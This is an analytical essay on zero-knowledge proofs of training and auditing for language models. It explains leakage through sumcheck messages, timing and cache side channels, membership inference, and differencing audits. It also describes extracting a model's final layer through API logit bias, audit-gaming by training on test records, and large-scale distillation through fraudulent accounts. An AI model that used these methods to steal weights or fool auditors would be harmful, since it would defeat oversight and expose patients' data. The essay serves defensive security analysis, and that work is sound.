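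If the developer proved each of thousands of training steps separately, the auditor would have thousands of proofs to check. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a recursive system called Kaizen, in which each step's proof also shows that the previous step's proof was valid. The auditor checks only the last proof, which is 1.36 megabytes and takes 103 milliseconds to check, however long the training run. In *zkDL*, the developer instead proves up to 1,024 steps together. This makes proving faster, but the developer has to keep the checkpoint from every one of those steps and protect each one as another copy of the secret weights.

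In both systems, the developer's work grows with the number of training steps. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* by proving that the committed model is close to the best possible one for the committed data, whatever steps led to it. This approach suits simple models with a single best solution. Nobody can compute the best possible language model for a given text, so the medical developer would still have to prove the training step by step.

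### How a short proof can leak

Much of the work of proving a training step is proving sums, because each entry in a matrix product is a sum. The usual method is the sumcheck protocol. Suppose the developer claims that the four weights in the small matrix add up to 11, and the auditor wants to check this without seeing the weights.

1. The developer adds up each row but leaves the row number x open, and sends s(x) = W(x, 0) + W(x, 1) = 7 − 3x. The auditor checks that s(0) + s(1) = 7 + 4 = 11.
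2. The auditor picks a random x, say 4, for which s(4) = −5. The developer sends W(4, y) = −2 − y, and the auditor checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are −2 and −3, add up to −5.
3. The auditor picks a random y, say 7. The formula gives −9, and the developer proves that the committed polynomial really has this value at (4, 7).

Each round halves the number of terms left to add, so a sum of 17 billion terms takes 34 rounds. A developer who lied about the total would almost certainly fail the check, but the exchange reveals information about the weights. The 7 and the 4 in the first round are the sums of the two rows, and the second round gives the auditor another equation. If the auditor repeated the exchange with a different random x, they could solve for all four weights.

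With 13 billion weights, the auditor would get a few dozen numbers from each such sum, far too few to reconstruct the model. But an auditor who suspects that the developer used a particular model or article can compute the same numbers from its own copy and compare them, just as it could with an unsalted hash. The length of a proof only limits how much can leak, and a proof the size of Kaizen's has room for more than 200,000 words of patients' notes.

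To stop the leak, the developer can commit beforehand to a random polynomial of the same shape as W. The two sides then run the rounds on W plus a random multiple of that polynomial, so every number the auditor sees includes a random part it doesn't know. Sun and colleagues write that this masking adds almost no overhead for large inputs. However, if a faulty program set every mask to zero, its proofs would still pass the auditor's checks, and the developer would get no warning that the proofs were leaking information.

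### The simulator

A proof is zero-knowledge if the auditor could have made up the whole exchange on its own. The real exchange then can't have taught the auditor anything new. Cryptographers use this definition because checking for particular leaks can never show that there are none.

More precisely, the auditor's view consists of every message it receives plus its own random choices. A proof system is zero-knowledge if there is an efficient program, the simulator, that receives only the public statement x and produces fake views that nobody can tell from real ones. For any efficient test A that outputs 0 or 1,

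|Pr[A(real view) = 1] − Pr[A(simulator's output) = 1]|

must be negligible.

In a small example, the developer wants to prove that it knows a value m and randomness r that produce the commitment 6, without revealing m or r. Its secret pair is m = 3 and r = 5.

1. The developer picks two random numbers, a = 1 and b = 2, and sends t = 4^a × 9^b, which is 2 modulo 23.
2. The auditor replies with a random challenge, c = 3.
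3. The developer sends u = a + cm = 10 and v = b + cr = 17, which is 6 modulo 11.
4. The auditor checks that 4^u × 9^v equals t × 6^c. Both are 18 modulo 23, so it accepts.

The auditor has seen the numbers 2, 3, 10 and 6. A simulator can produce the same numbers without knowing m or r. It picks c = 3, u = 10 and v = 6 at random, then solves the auditor's equation for t and gets 2. A developer who held the value 7 and randomness 10 could also have produced these messages, with a = 0 and b = 9.

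The simulator's trick would not work on a live auditor, because a real prover has to send t before it sees the challenge. So the proof can convince the auditor even though anyone could fake a record of it.

This definition assumes that the auditor picks its challenges at random, as the protocol requires. A dishonest auditor might instead choose them to extract information. Many systems prevent this by computing each challenge as a hash of the messages so far, which also lets the developer produce the whole proof without the auditor.

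Liao and colleagues define VeriLoRA's zero knowledge in this way. They say the original model's weights, the added LoRA weights and their updates, the intermediate values and the training data all stay private. Their brief argument relies largely on the hiding property of Hyrax commitments. That property protects the matrices themselves, but the messages in each sumcheck also need masks, as the row sums showed.

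### The machine that makes the proof

A proof doesn't hide the weights or training text from whoever controls the computer that makes it, because that computer has to load both unencrypted, repeat the training arithmetic on whole numbers, and commit to the results. The threat model in *zkDL* includes only a developer who holds the secrets and a curious auditor, so it doesn't cover a cloud company that runs the computer.

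A cloud company that rents out the proving machine also has much longer to copy these secrets than it would during ordinary training. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving a LoRA step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. The proving machine handles more secret material than the training machine, because the developer must account for every intermediate value. For one step of a model with 7 billion weights, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because it processes one layer at a time.

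For a small job, the developer could buy a suitable GPU and make the proof in its own office, which would keep the cloud company out of the proving stage. A larger job needs rented machines, so the developer would have to trust their owner or make the proof inside an enclave.

### What developers can prove today

The table shows the resources that four systems use to prove training. *zkDL* and VeriLoRA each ran on one A100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU from 2020.

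| System | What it trains | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Image network, 10 million weights, 64 images per step | 0.86 seconds per step, when proving 1,024 together | 0.19 seconds per step |
| Kaizen | Image network (VGG-11), 10 million weights, 16 images per step | 22 minutes per step | 0.1 seconds for the whole run |
| Confidential-DPproof | Image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures | About 100 hours for the whole run | |
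| VeriLoRA | Language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, LoRA only, one passage per step | 2 to 4 minutes per step, plus 3 to 9 minutes for commitments | 2 to 4 seconds per step |

The 22 minutes for Kaizen comes from its 2024 preprint, while Liang and colleagues cite about 15 minutes. Confidential-DPproof proves a narrower claim than the others, that the developer followed a training procedure designed to protect the people in the data. Liang and colleagues report that it took around 100 hours even for a set of tiny pictures.

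VeriLoRA is the closest match for the medical developer. Xia and colleagues, one of whom also helped design VeriLoRA, tested it by proving one training step for a model with 13 billion weights and a passage of 2,048 tokens. The proof needed 45 gigabytes of GPU memory and took 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte card. At that speed, proving a LoRA job on 10 million tokens of medical text would take about 18 days on one GPU, plus some one-off preparation. A developer could reasonably do that today, at least if it trained on one passage at a time.

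Proving time grows with the amount of training text. Proving training on Me-LLaMA's 129 billion tokens would take one GPU about 650 years, or a thousand GPUs about eight months. At the same rate, the 5.93 trillion tokens used to pretrain the smaller Olmo 3 model would take about 30,000 GPU-years. These estimates are too low because they assume LoRA. Both runs changed every weight in the model, so the proofs would have to cover far more updates and commit to billions of new weights at each step. If proofs cost a thousand times as much as training, a proof for GPT-4's reported $78 million run would cost $78 billion.

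Proving is getting faster. Xia and colleagues list a newer LoRA system, VFT, that reports 17 to 31 seconds per step at the same passage length on two to four GPUs, though its designers don't give the size of the model. Proofs that a finished model produced a given output are improving faster. The best-known system from 2024 needed about 0.39 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights, and a company called Attestable now reports 0.019 seconds for one with 31 billion. However, that model's weights are public, so the company didn't need to hide them. Proofs of pretraining remain far out of reach, and even after a further hundredfold improvement, one would cost ten times as much as the training.

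### What hiding costs the auditor

An auditor who can't see the training data can't notice anything odd about it. Luck and colleagues show how a dishonest developer could exploit this while following every rule of the proof system.

In one example, an insurance company saves money by denying claims and must show an auditor that its model is accurate. The auditor uses a public set of test records, which the company has seen in advance. The company adds each test record to its training data with the correct answer, along with slightly altered copies that all have the answer "deny". It trains honestly on this data, and the model answers the test records correctly but denies nearly everything else. The company can then truthfully prove that it trained the committed model correctly on the committed data and that the model scores well on the test.

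Luck and colleagues tried versions of this attack on six public datasets, mostly with 1,000 test records each. In the most striking case, a model passed an audit with over 99 per cent accuracy but got less than 30 per cent right on fresh records from the same source. An auditor who could read the training data would have noticed that it contained every test record, each surrounded by near-copies marked "deny".

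Statistical tests on the hidden data would not help much, because the company can add more copies of the test records until the averages in its training data match those in the auditor's set. Luck and colleagues prove that this defeats a family of such tests. Most of their evidence comes from decision trees, which memorise individual records easily, and they report only preliminary results for neural networks. They reviewed nine published schemes for auditing hidden models and found six at least partly vulnerable.

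Their remedy is to change the order of events:

1. The developer commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws a fresh set of test records at random.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge how well the committed model does on them.

The developer can no longer train on the test, because the test did not exist when the model was fixed. Liang and colleagues use the same order for language models. The auditor also needs enough records to make a lucky result unlikely. With n records and a margin of δ, the chance of wrongly passing a bad model is at most 2e^(−2nδ²), as is the chance of wrongly failing a good one. With 10,000 records and a margin of 2 percentage points, each chance is below one in a thousand. An auditor who wants an error rate of 5 per cent would accept a measured rate of up to 7 per cent, and could be confident that the true rate was no higher than 9 per cent. Narrowing the margin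 to 1 point with the same confidence takes 40,000 records.

This protects the auditor without exposing the model, but the developer has to see the test records to make the proof, so the auditor can't safely reuse them. It has to collect new ones for each audit, which may be slow and expensive for medical questions that need an expert's answer. More elaborate cryptography could keep the test hidden from the developer, but it would take more computing.

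The remedy does not work for claims about training that no test set can check. Confidential-DPproof certifies one such claim, differential privacy, which is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the finished model. The developer achieves this by adding random noise during training, scaled to the influence of a single record. If the developer includes 50 copies of one patient's record, that patient has up to 50 times the influence, but the noise stays the same. The proof is still valid because the developer did the arithmetic correctly, but the certificate overstates the patient's protection.

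Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record with a personal key. The developer would then prove that no two records in the hidden data carry the same person's signature. They leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would stop more general attacks. The scheme would also be harder for the medical developer, because its text comes from a licensor and the patients described in it have probably never signed anything.

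## What the public part of a proof reveals

A zero-knowledge proof hides the witness (the private inputs) but not the statement, the public part that sets out the claim. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) states that a proof reveals nothing about the private inputs "beyond what the output and public inputs contain". A developer can therefore reveal a secret through the statement even if the proof system has no flaws.

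*Cheesecloth* (2023), which presents a system for proving that a program has a security flaw, lists the information that some general tools disclose when they prove a program's execution. Some publish an upper limit on how long the program ran, others publish a limit for every loop, and one discloses each instruction that ran. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026), which concerns proofs that a secret system meets a public specification, describes an extreme case in which only one system fits the specification, so anyone who can check the proof could reconstruct the system. The paper leaves the choice of a safe specification to the user.

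The medical developer's claim has a mild form of this problem. If the statement names the licensor's catalogue, anybody who can buy the catalogue can learn what the developer trained on, even though the commitment hides the text.

### What a proof of training makes public

An auditor can't check a proof without knowing which calculation it covers, so most systems put the shape of the calculation in the statement. *FairZK* (2025), which proves how fairly a secret model treats different people, reveals to the verifier the matrix dimensions, the number of layers and the type of activation function. The statement in *ServeGuard* (2026), a scheme for checking secret fine-tuning weights, also includes a hash of the starting model, the numeric scale and range, and the layer the proof covers. A competitor can learn from that last item which layers the developer adapted.

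Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' protocol, ZKAudit, covers training itself, though only for small image and recommendation models. The developer publishes one commitment per training record, at least one proof per batch, and a commitment to the final weights. A competitor can count the commitments to learn the exact size of the dataset and count the proofs to estimate the number of training steps.

| Public item | What a competitor learns | How to hide it | Cost |
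|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The model's design, unless it is already public | A circuit that covers several designs, or a secret program | A few extra seconds per proof, up to thousands of times more work |
| Tensor sizes | The number of weights | Padding with zeros and dummy layers | Longer proofs |
| Records and steps | The size of the dataset and the computing budget | Dummy records and steps | A dummy step costs as much as a real one |
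| Numeric scale and range | The precision, and a ceiling on the largest weight | One standard setting for all models | Sometimes longer proofs |
| Commitments | Which proofs concern the same model, and when the model changes | Fresh randomness | Small |
| Claimed result | How good the model is, and perhaps whether a record was used | Proving only that the result is in a range | Small |

A competitor can learn more by combining some of these items. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a competitor who knows the number of weights and tokens can estimate how much computation the training used. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion weights and 5.93 trillion tokens, the rule gives about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. The medical developer gives away little this way because its architecture is already public, but a frontier developer could reveal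 its architecture, its model's size and the amount of computation in one document.

A developer's choice of numeric scale, the factor applied to every value before rounding, can leak information. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues raised the scale from 2¹² to 2¹⁵, the time to prove one training step on one picture rose from 47.5 to 328.3 seconds. A developer might therefore pick the smallest scale that still works for its model, and that choice would reveal something about the weights. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) describes the same problem in proofs that a logical formula has no solution. The fastest setting depends on the secret, so the paper recommends fixing the setting in advance and warns that running several settings on one secret may leak more.

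### Padding, secret programs and general-purpose circuits

A developer can hide a model's exact size by rounding it up. The proof systems already pad each table of numbers to a power of two, so widths of 5,000 and 8,000 would look the same in a statement that gave only the padded size. How much proving time the rounding adds depends on the part of the model. In *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a language model's answers layer by layer, the feed-forward part took 4.8 seconds to prove at a width of 64 and 6.3 seconds at 768, because a lookup table takes up most of the time at any width. Attention's proving time grows with the square of the width, so doubling the width would roughly quadruple it.

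Dummy layers can hide how many layers a model has. In most language models, each layer adds its result to the numbers it received, so a layer whose weights are all zero changes nothing. Padding a model from 40 layers to 64 would make the proof about 60 per cent longer. If the learning rate is secret, a developer can also hide the number of training steps by adding dummy steps with a learning rate of zero. The LoRA job on 10 million tokens that would take about 18 days to prove has roughly 4,900 steps. Padding it to 8,192 steps would increase the proving time to 31 days.

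In some designs, the length of the proof does not reveal the number of training steps. Kaizen, the recursive system from *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, does not require the developer to fix that number in advance. Tan and colleagues' proof for simple models does not cover the steps at all.

A developer could hide the architecture by committing to the program as well as the data. *Efficient Functional Commitments* (Boneh, Nguyen and Ozdemir, 2021) shows how to commit to a secret function f and later prove that y = f(x) while revealing nothing else about f. The method works for any calculation up to a fixed size. *Improving Function-Hiding Functional Commitments* (Daza, Montes and Ràfols) shrinks the proofs to under 1.6 kilobytes, less than a tenth of the earlier size.

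A general method of this kind can't easily use the shortcuts that make proofs about language models practical. Suppose a model with a width of 5,120 processes 512 tokens. Multiplying the tokens' 512 × 5,120 table by a 5,120 × 5,120 weight matrix takes 13.4 billion multiplications. A circuit that proved each multiplication separately would have to handle all of them, while the sumcheck method only has to process the entries of the table and the matrix, about 29 million numbers, which is roughly 465 times fewer.

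Another approach is a universal circuit, which can imitate any circuit up to a given size and takes the choice of circuit as a secret input. According to *Raziel* (2018), a paper on private blockchain programs, outsiders learn only the size and the number of inputs and outputs. A universal circuit for k operations needs at least on the order of k log k operations, which is about 30 times as many when k is one billion. Combined with the lost shortcut, this makes the work roughly 14,000 times larger.

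A secret program also undermines the medical claim. The developer could write the forum posts, or even a finished set of weights, into the program, then truthfully prove that the program's only input was the licensed text. A circuit that simulates a processor reduces this risk, because the program is then an ordinary file and the statement being proved can limit its length. A 100-kilobyte training script can hold at most about 25,000 tokens of undeclared text. The auditor would still need some proof that the script trains a model at all.

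A compromise that takes less computation is to publish a menu of designs and keep the choice among them secret. Liang and colleagues describe language models as one shared structure with two kinds of normalisation, two ways of marking word positions, three kinds of attention and two kinds of activation, which makes 24 combinations. A circuit could prove every option and secretly select the right results. Judging by their measurements on models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, proving normalisation and activation twice would add about 6 to 8 seconds to a proof of 41 to 59 seconds. Proving all three kinds of attention would add more, since attention takes up most of the proving time.

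### Testing a committed model with zkLLMPoT

Liang and colleagues' system, zkLLMPoT, avoids several of these leaks because it proves how well the finished model performs and leaves the training out. The statement contains the architecture, the objective (the rule for scoring the model), the test text, a commitment to the weights, and the claimed score v. It includes no step count or commitment to the training data. The numeric scale and the lookup tables are also public, but they don't depend on the weights. The witness consists of the weights and the intermediate values.

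The default objective is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token:

v = −Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

Liang and colleagues cite published results in which extra training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99 per token, while its loss on general text rose from 1.19 to 1.63. A loss of 1.32 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^−1.32, or 27 per cent, and a loss of 0.99 means 37 per cent. An auditor could look for a change like this in the medical model.

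The auditor first sets the objective and a range of acceptable scores, and the developer builds a matching circuit. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor picks the test text, as in the audits that Luck and colleagues recommend. The auditor accepts if the proof is valid and the score lies within the range.

Committing to 13 billion weights takes 27 to 31 minutes at the rate Liang and colleagues measured, 124 to 142 seconds per billion. The developer does this once and can reuse the result in later audits. A proof then takes 131 seconds and covers one passage of 512 tokens, so an audit with 10,000 passages would take one GPU about 15 days if each passage needed its own proof.

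Liang and colleagues estimated these times by timing the main operations separately on an A100 GPU and adding up the results according to how often each model uses them. For the larger models, they interpolated some times from measurements at other sizes. They used made-up numbers in tables of the right shape instead of a trained model's weights. They had the GPU to themselves, and saw slowdowns of up to 70 times when other users shared it. The figures make a proof of this kind look practical, but they do not include an end-to-end run on a real 13-billion-weight model.

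### Publishing the score or only a pass

In zkLLMPoT, the auditor sees the score and compares it with the accepted range. The developer could instead keep the score hidden in its commitment and prove that it falls within that range, so the auditor would learn only that the model passed. This should add little to the proving time, because the whole calculation from the model's output to the loss accounts for at most 1.5 per cent of it.

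If the score is a 16-bit number, publishing it reveals at most 16 bits about the weights, and a thousand audits reveal at most 16,000 bits. The weights take up 13 billion × 16 = 208 billion bits, 13 million times as many as the thousand audits could reveal. An auditor who extracted 16 new bits from every audit would need 13 billion audits to get the whole model, which would take one GPU 54,000 years at 131 seconds per audit.

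The margin is smaller if the developer used LoRA on a public model, because then only the added weights are secret. A typical small configuration might add 6.6 million weights, or 105 million bits, which is still about 6,500 times more than a thousand audits could reveal.

A pass or fail reveals at most one bit, and usually less, because the auditor probably expected a pass. But an auditor who can keep changing the range can halve the interval containing the score with each audit, so 16 audits on the same text reveal the full 16-bit value. The developer should agree to a range only once for each test.

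### When one bit is too many

The number of bits leaked measures how much of the model escapes, but it is a poor guide to the harm to a patient. Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model built to study a disease. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was used to train it may conclude that the patient has the disease.

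The attack works because models often do better on the data they trained on than on new data. Shokri and colleagues trained "shadow models" to imitate the target, using data they controlled, so they knew which records each shadow model had used. They then trained a classifier to tell from a model's answers whether a record was in its training data. Against models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the classifier's median accuracy was 94 per cent for Google's service and 74 per cent for Amazon's. On a Texas hospital-discharge dataset it was right more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

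Those were small classifiers, and the leak was worse when a model had fitted its training data too closely. A language model that saw a passage once among billions of tokens probably leaks much less about it. The medical developer is more exposed if it trained on a small licensed collection several times.

Liang and colleagues present a membership check, which tests whether a passage was in the training data, as one use of their system. The auditor submits a single passage, and an unusually low loss suggests that the model has memorised it. A publisher could look for its own articles this way, but an attacker could also test a patient's record. The attacker can run the public starting model on the record too, and compare the drop in loss with the drop on similar records. Suppose the loss fell from 1.32 to about 0.99 on similar records, but to 0.45 on this one. That would be strong evidence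 that the developer trained on the record, and the proof guarantees that the developer has not blurred the reported loss.

Hiding the score does not help here, because the attacker can still ask whether the loss is below 0.7, and that one-bit answer can disclose the patient's illness even if the proof is perfectly zero-knowledge.

### ZKAudit's free choice of question

The auditor in zkLLMPoT can ask only how the model scores on some text. ZKAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, lets the auditor send any function F of the training data and the weights after the developer has proved the training. The developer computes F privately, publishes the output and proves that it is correct.

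The copyright audit compares every item in the training set with a copyright holder's work and proves that none is too similar. Auditing 1,020 pictures of flowers cost $108, about 10 cents each. If an attacker submitted a patient's record in place of the copyrighted work, the same function, F, would show whether the developer had trained on it. The attacker would not need to guess from the model's behaviour, because F reads the training data directly.

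An auditor can also extract details that the model never learned. A century contains 36,525 days, and 16 yes-or-no answers can distinguish 65,536 possibilities, so 16 audits are enough to find one patient's date of birth. The bit count that made a thousand loss values look harmless would also make this leak look negligible, even though its 16 bits reveal a date of birth.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues recognise that the audit function F could return the whole training set, and say that the developer may then refuse to take part. But if the developer refuses membership questions only when the answer is yes, its refusal reveals the answer. It has to decide from the function alone, before computing the result. That is difficult for an arbitrary function, because a question that looks like a harmless statistic may single out one person. A short list of approved functions would be safer, although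 it would give up some of the flexibility that makes ZKAudit attractive.

### Averages, noise and a limit on audits

The obvious defence is to refuse questions about single records and publish only averages over, say, 1,000 of them. An attacker can get around this with two audits, one on 1,000 records and one on the same set without the patient's. If the averages are a and b, the patient's loss is

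1,000a − 999b

If a 16-bit score covers the range from 0 to 16, its steps are 0.00024 apart, so rounding shifts each average by at most 0.00012. The attacker's result is then off by at most 0.24, an error small enough to tell a loss of 0.45 from one of 0.99.

Shokri and colleagues tested less precise outputs as a defence, which also helps here. If the developer rounds the averages to two decimal places, the attacker's result can be off by as much as 10, which makes it useless, but the auditor can still see the improvement from 1.32 to 0.99. However, rounding is predictable, and an attacker who repeats the attack with different companion records can average out the errors.

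Random noise is harder to remove. If the developer adds noise of about 0.005 to each average, an honest auditor will hardly notice, but the attacker's subtraction will amplify the noise to about 7. To bring the error down to 0.25, the attacker would have to repeat both audits around 800 times. Each audit takes the developer about 36 hours of GPU time, so all 1,600 would take more than six GPU-years. A limit of a few dozen audits would stop the attack long before the GPU time became prohibitive.

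The limit on audits has to cover everyone who might share results, because ten auditors with 160 audits each could together learn as much as one auditor with 1,600. The developer also has to check the test text for repeats. An attacker who submits 1,000 near-copies of one record gets that record's loss as the average, and noise of 0.005 won't hide it.

A developer who could choose the noise could make the model look better than it is, so the proof must also show the auditor that the noise was random. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) uses zero-knowledge proofs to verify this kind of noise, in settings where people add it to their own data.

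Differential privacy, which adds the noise during training, protects against loss-based audits more thoroughly because it limits what any later calculation on the weights can reveal about one record. However, it reduces accuracy, and the proof takes a long time. Confidential-DPproof took 100 hours for a model with 41,000 weights, and its auditor had to stay online throughout. The medical model is more than 300,000 times larger. Training noise would also give no protection against a ZKAudit question answered directly from the records.

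### Proofs that share a secret

A developer normally commits to its weights once and reuses the commitment, which lets outsiders recognise proofs about the same model. Sometimes this is intended. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), the developer publishes test results with a fixed hash of the weights, so that a customer can later demand proof that an answer came from the tested model. But a competitor can use the same hash to see whether two products share a model and when the developer replaces that model.

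A developer using Pedersen commitments can multiply each string in a commitment by a fresh random power of the public number h. This produces a new commitment to the same weights with no visible connection to the old one. An auditor who needs to confirm the connection can receive the powers privately and check it without learning anything about the weights. For 13 billion weights, the developer has to change about 114,000 strings, which is far quicker than committing again.

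The commitments to the data also need a new salt for every record and model. ZKAudit sorts its commitments before publishing them, so their order reveals nothing. But if the developer reused the salts for a second model, a competitor could count the matching commitments to find out how many records the two models share.

Repeated proofs about one secret are much more dangerous if the proof system lacks zero knowledge. *Chosen-Instance Attack*, a 2024 article by Nicolas Mohnblatt for the investment firm Bain Capital Crypto, describes an attacker who requests proofs of different statements that all have the same secret witness. Each proof reveals some values of the polynomial that encodes the witness, often 20 to 50 in systems built on hashes, and the attacker eventually has enough to reconstruct the witness.

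An auditor in zkLLMPoT is well placed for such an attack, because it picks new text for each audit while the weights stay the same. Liang and colleagues explain that in the basic form of their commitment, the developer would send a weighted sum of the rows of each table with every opening. For a LoRA matrix of 5,120 × 8 = 40,960 weights, padded to a table of 256 rows and 256 columns, the auditor could solve for the whole matrix after 256 openings with different weightings. Their full design prevents this by adding a random number to each row and never sending the sum. The estimate of 16 bits per audit holds only if the developer's software does this correctly.

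### How long the proof took

Zero knowledge covers the messages that the auditor receives, but not their timing. In *Remote Side-Channel Attacks on Anonymous Transactions*, Tramèr, Boneh and Paterson (2020) studied Zcash, a digital currency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide payments. They found that the time needed to make a proof depended on secret details of the payment, particularly the amount. An attacker who could measure that time could learn something about the payment, although the proof itself revealed nothing. According to Stanford University's summary of the work, the correlation is strong but may be hard to measure and exploit from a distance.

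Zellic's *Timing side channel in Groth16 proof generation* describes a smaller effect in Penumbra, another private payment system. Proofs there took about 341 or 334 milliseconds, depending on whether the secret amount was zero. Zellic rated the likelihood of an attack as low.

Proofs about language models could leak in a similar way, because a prover can save time by skipping zeros. Liang and colleagues note that their commitment method can skip padded zeros entirely. If the developer's software does so, the commitment time depends on the real number of weights, and an auditor who knew when the work started could estimate that number despite the padding. A commitment that arrived after 29 minutes would suggest about 13 billion weights, whatever size the statement gave. Many intermediate values in a model are also zero, and how many depends on the weights and the test text, so the time to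 prove a score might also reveal something about them.

Nobody appears to have measured this on a prover for machine learning. Liang and colleagues used made-up numbers instead of trained weights, so their timings can't settle the question. The work on payments suggests that a difference in timing is likely wherever the software skips zeros, but not that an auditor could learn much from it. Ordinary variation in a shared GPU's speed could easily hide a difference of a few per cent.

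Someone who can run a program on the proving machine can measure far more than the total time. Mukherjee, Rechberger and Schofnegger (2024) write in *Cache Timing Leakages in Zero-Knowledge Protocols* that side channels in proof systems have had "surprisingly little treatment so far". They examined software libraries that many proof systems use for arithmetic and hashing. Several took different amounts of time, or touched different parts of the processor's cache (its small, fast memory), depending on the secret values. An attacker who shares the processor can detect these differences and may recover part of the witness. This threatens a developer who makes its proofs on the cloud company's machines, even inside an enclave. Mukherjee and colleagues rewrote some of the libraries so that the timing no longer depended on the secrets, and the new versions ran only slightly slower.

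The auditor can time a proof only by when it arrives, so the developer can hide how long each proof took by sending them all after a fixed delay, such as an hour after receiving the test text. The delay must be long enough for the slowest proof, because a late one would show that the calculation had been unusually long.

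## What the public can learn from the model itself

Even if the cloud company never tampers with a server and every proof is perfectly zero-knowledge, the medical developer's model can reveal information through its answers. Suppose the developer sells access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send text to the model and receive its answers. The enclave releases these answers because they are its program's output. A commitment hides the stored weights, but not the text the model generates with them. Anyone with an account can collect the answers and try to calculate some of the weights, train a copy of the model, or recover passages of its training text.

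### Calculating weights from the answers

A language model's last step multiplies a list of h numbers, called the hidden state, by a matrix W, which has h columns and a row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token. LLaMA-style models with 13 billion weights have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden state of 5,120 numbers. Whatever the prompt, the list of 32,000 scores is a weighted sum of the same 5,120 columns of W, so the scores can't vary freely.

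Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to measure models they couldn't see inside. They sent many random prompts, put the lists of scores in a table, and counted how many lists were not combinations of earlier ones. For Pythia, an open model with 1.4 billion weights, the count rose with each prompt until it levelled off at about 2,048, the model's true hidden size. The same table also yields W, but with its columns mixed together in an unknown way.

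Commercial APIs didn't return full lists of scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the model's probabilities) for the top five tokens, and let customers add a bias to any token's score. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias B to push a chosen token i into the top five, then compared it with a reference token R:

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

where z is the hidden score and y is the log-probability that the API returns. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave them the whole list.

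*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* recovered the full last matrix of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. For two versions of the newer gpt-3.5-turbo, it found the hidden size for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the matrix would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI had given permission for the test and confirmed the sizes, but asked the researchers not to publish those for gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

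In a model with 13 billion weights, the last matrix holds 32,000 × 5,120 = 164 million of them, or 1.3 per cent. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the extraction to earlier layers. It would reveal almost nothing new about the medical developer's model, because the model's size is public, and so is the last matrix if fine-tuning left it unchanged. For a frontier developer, it would reveal a good clue to the size of a secret model.

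Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) tried to recover more of the last layer in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. Most models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length before the final multiplication, which forces the scores onto the surface of a many-dimensional ellipse. Fitting that ellipse reveals much of the mixing that the earlier attack left unknown. They fitted it for a model with 1 million weights and a hidden size of 64. The fitting time grows with the sixth power of the hidden size, so a hidden size of 5,120 would take about 260 billion times as long. They wrote that OpenAI's API still let users find the log-probability of any token, so the main obstacle was the computation.

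### Training a copy

A competitor who wants the model's abilities doesn't need its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences, points out that distillation requires no knowledge of the teacher's architecture, only standard fine-tuning tools.

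Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, measured how much a copier gains from different kinds of access. They fine-tuned a small public model, Qwen3-0.6B, on school mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0 to 44.6 per cent. They then tried to give a second copy of the public model the same skill, using only what an API might return:

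- With the scores of only the top few tokens, the student gained 12 per cent of the improvement.
- With the scores of every token, it gained 56 per cent.
- With the teacher's written answers, it gained 96 per cent.

The written answers were the most useful because they included the teacher's step-by-step working. Hiding the scores therefore does little to stop a copier, though it makes the attack on the last layer harder.

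The medical developer's model, like the teacher in this experiment, is fine-tuned from a public model. A thief can download that public model and then has to copy only what the fine-tuning added. But the 96 per cent result comes from a very small model and one narrow skill, and medical knowledge may be harder to copy.

A copy of a language model can have the original's skill but word its answers differently. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compared several ways of copying language models. The copy made with one method, Model Leeching, came close to the best on test accuracy, but its answers resembled the original's least. A developer who looked for stolen copies by comparing their wording could miss it.

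Companies have reportedly done this on a large scale. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven companies. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. A copier may not need accounts, since Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude.

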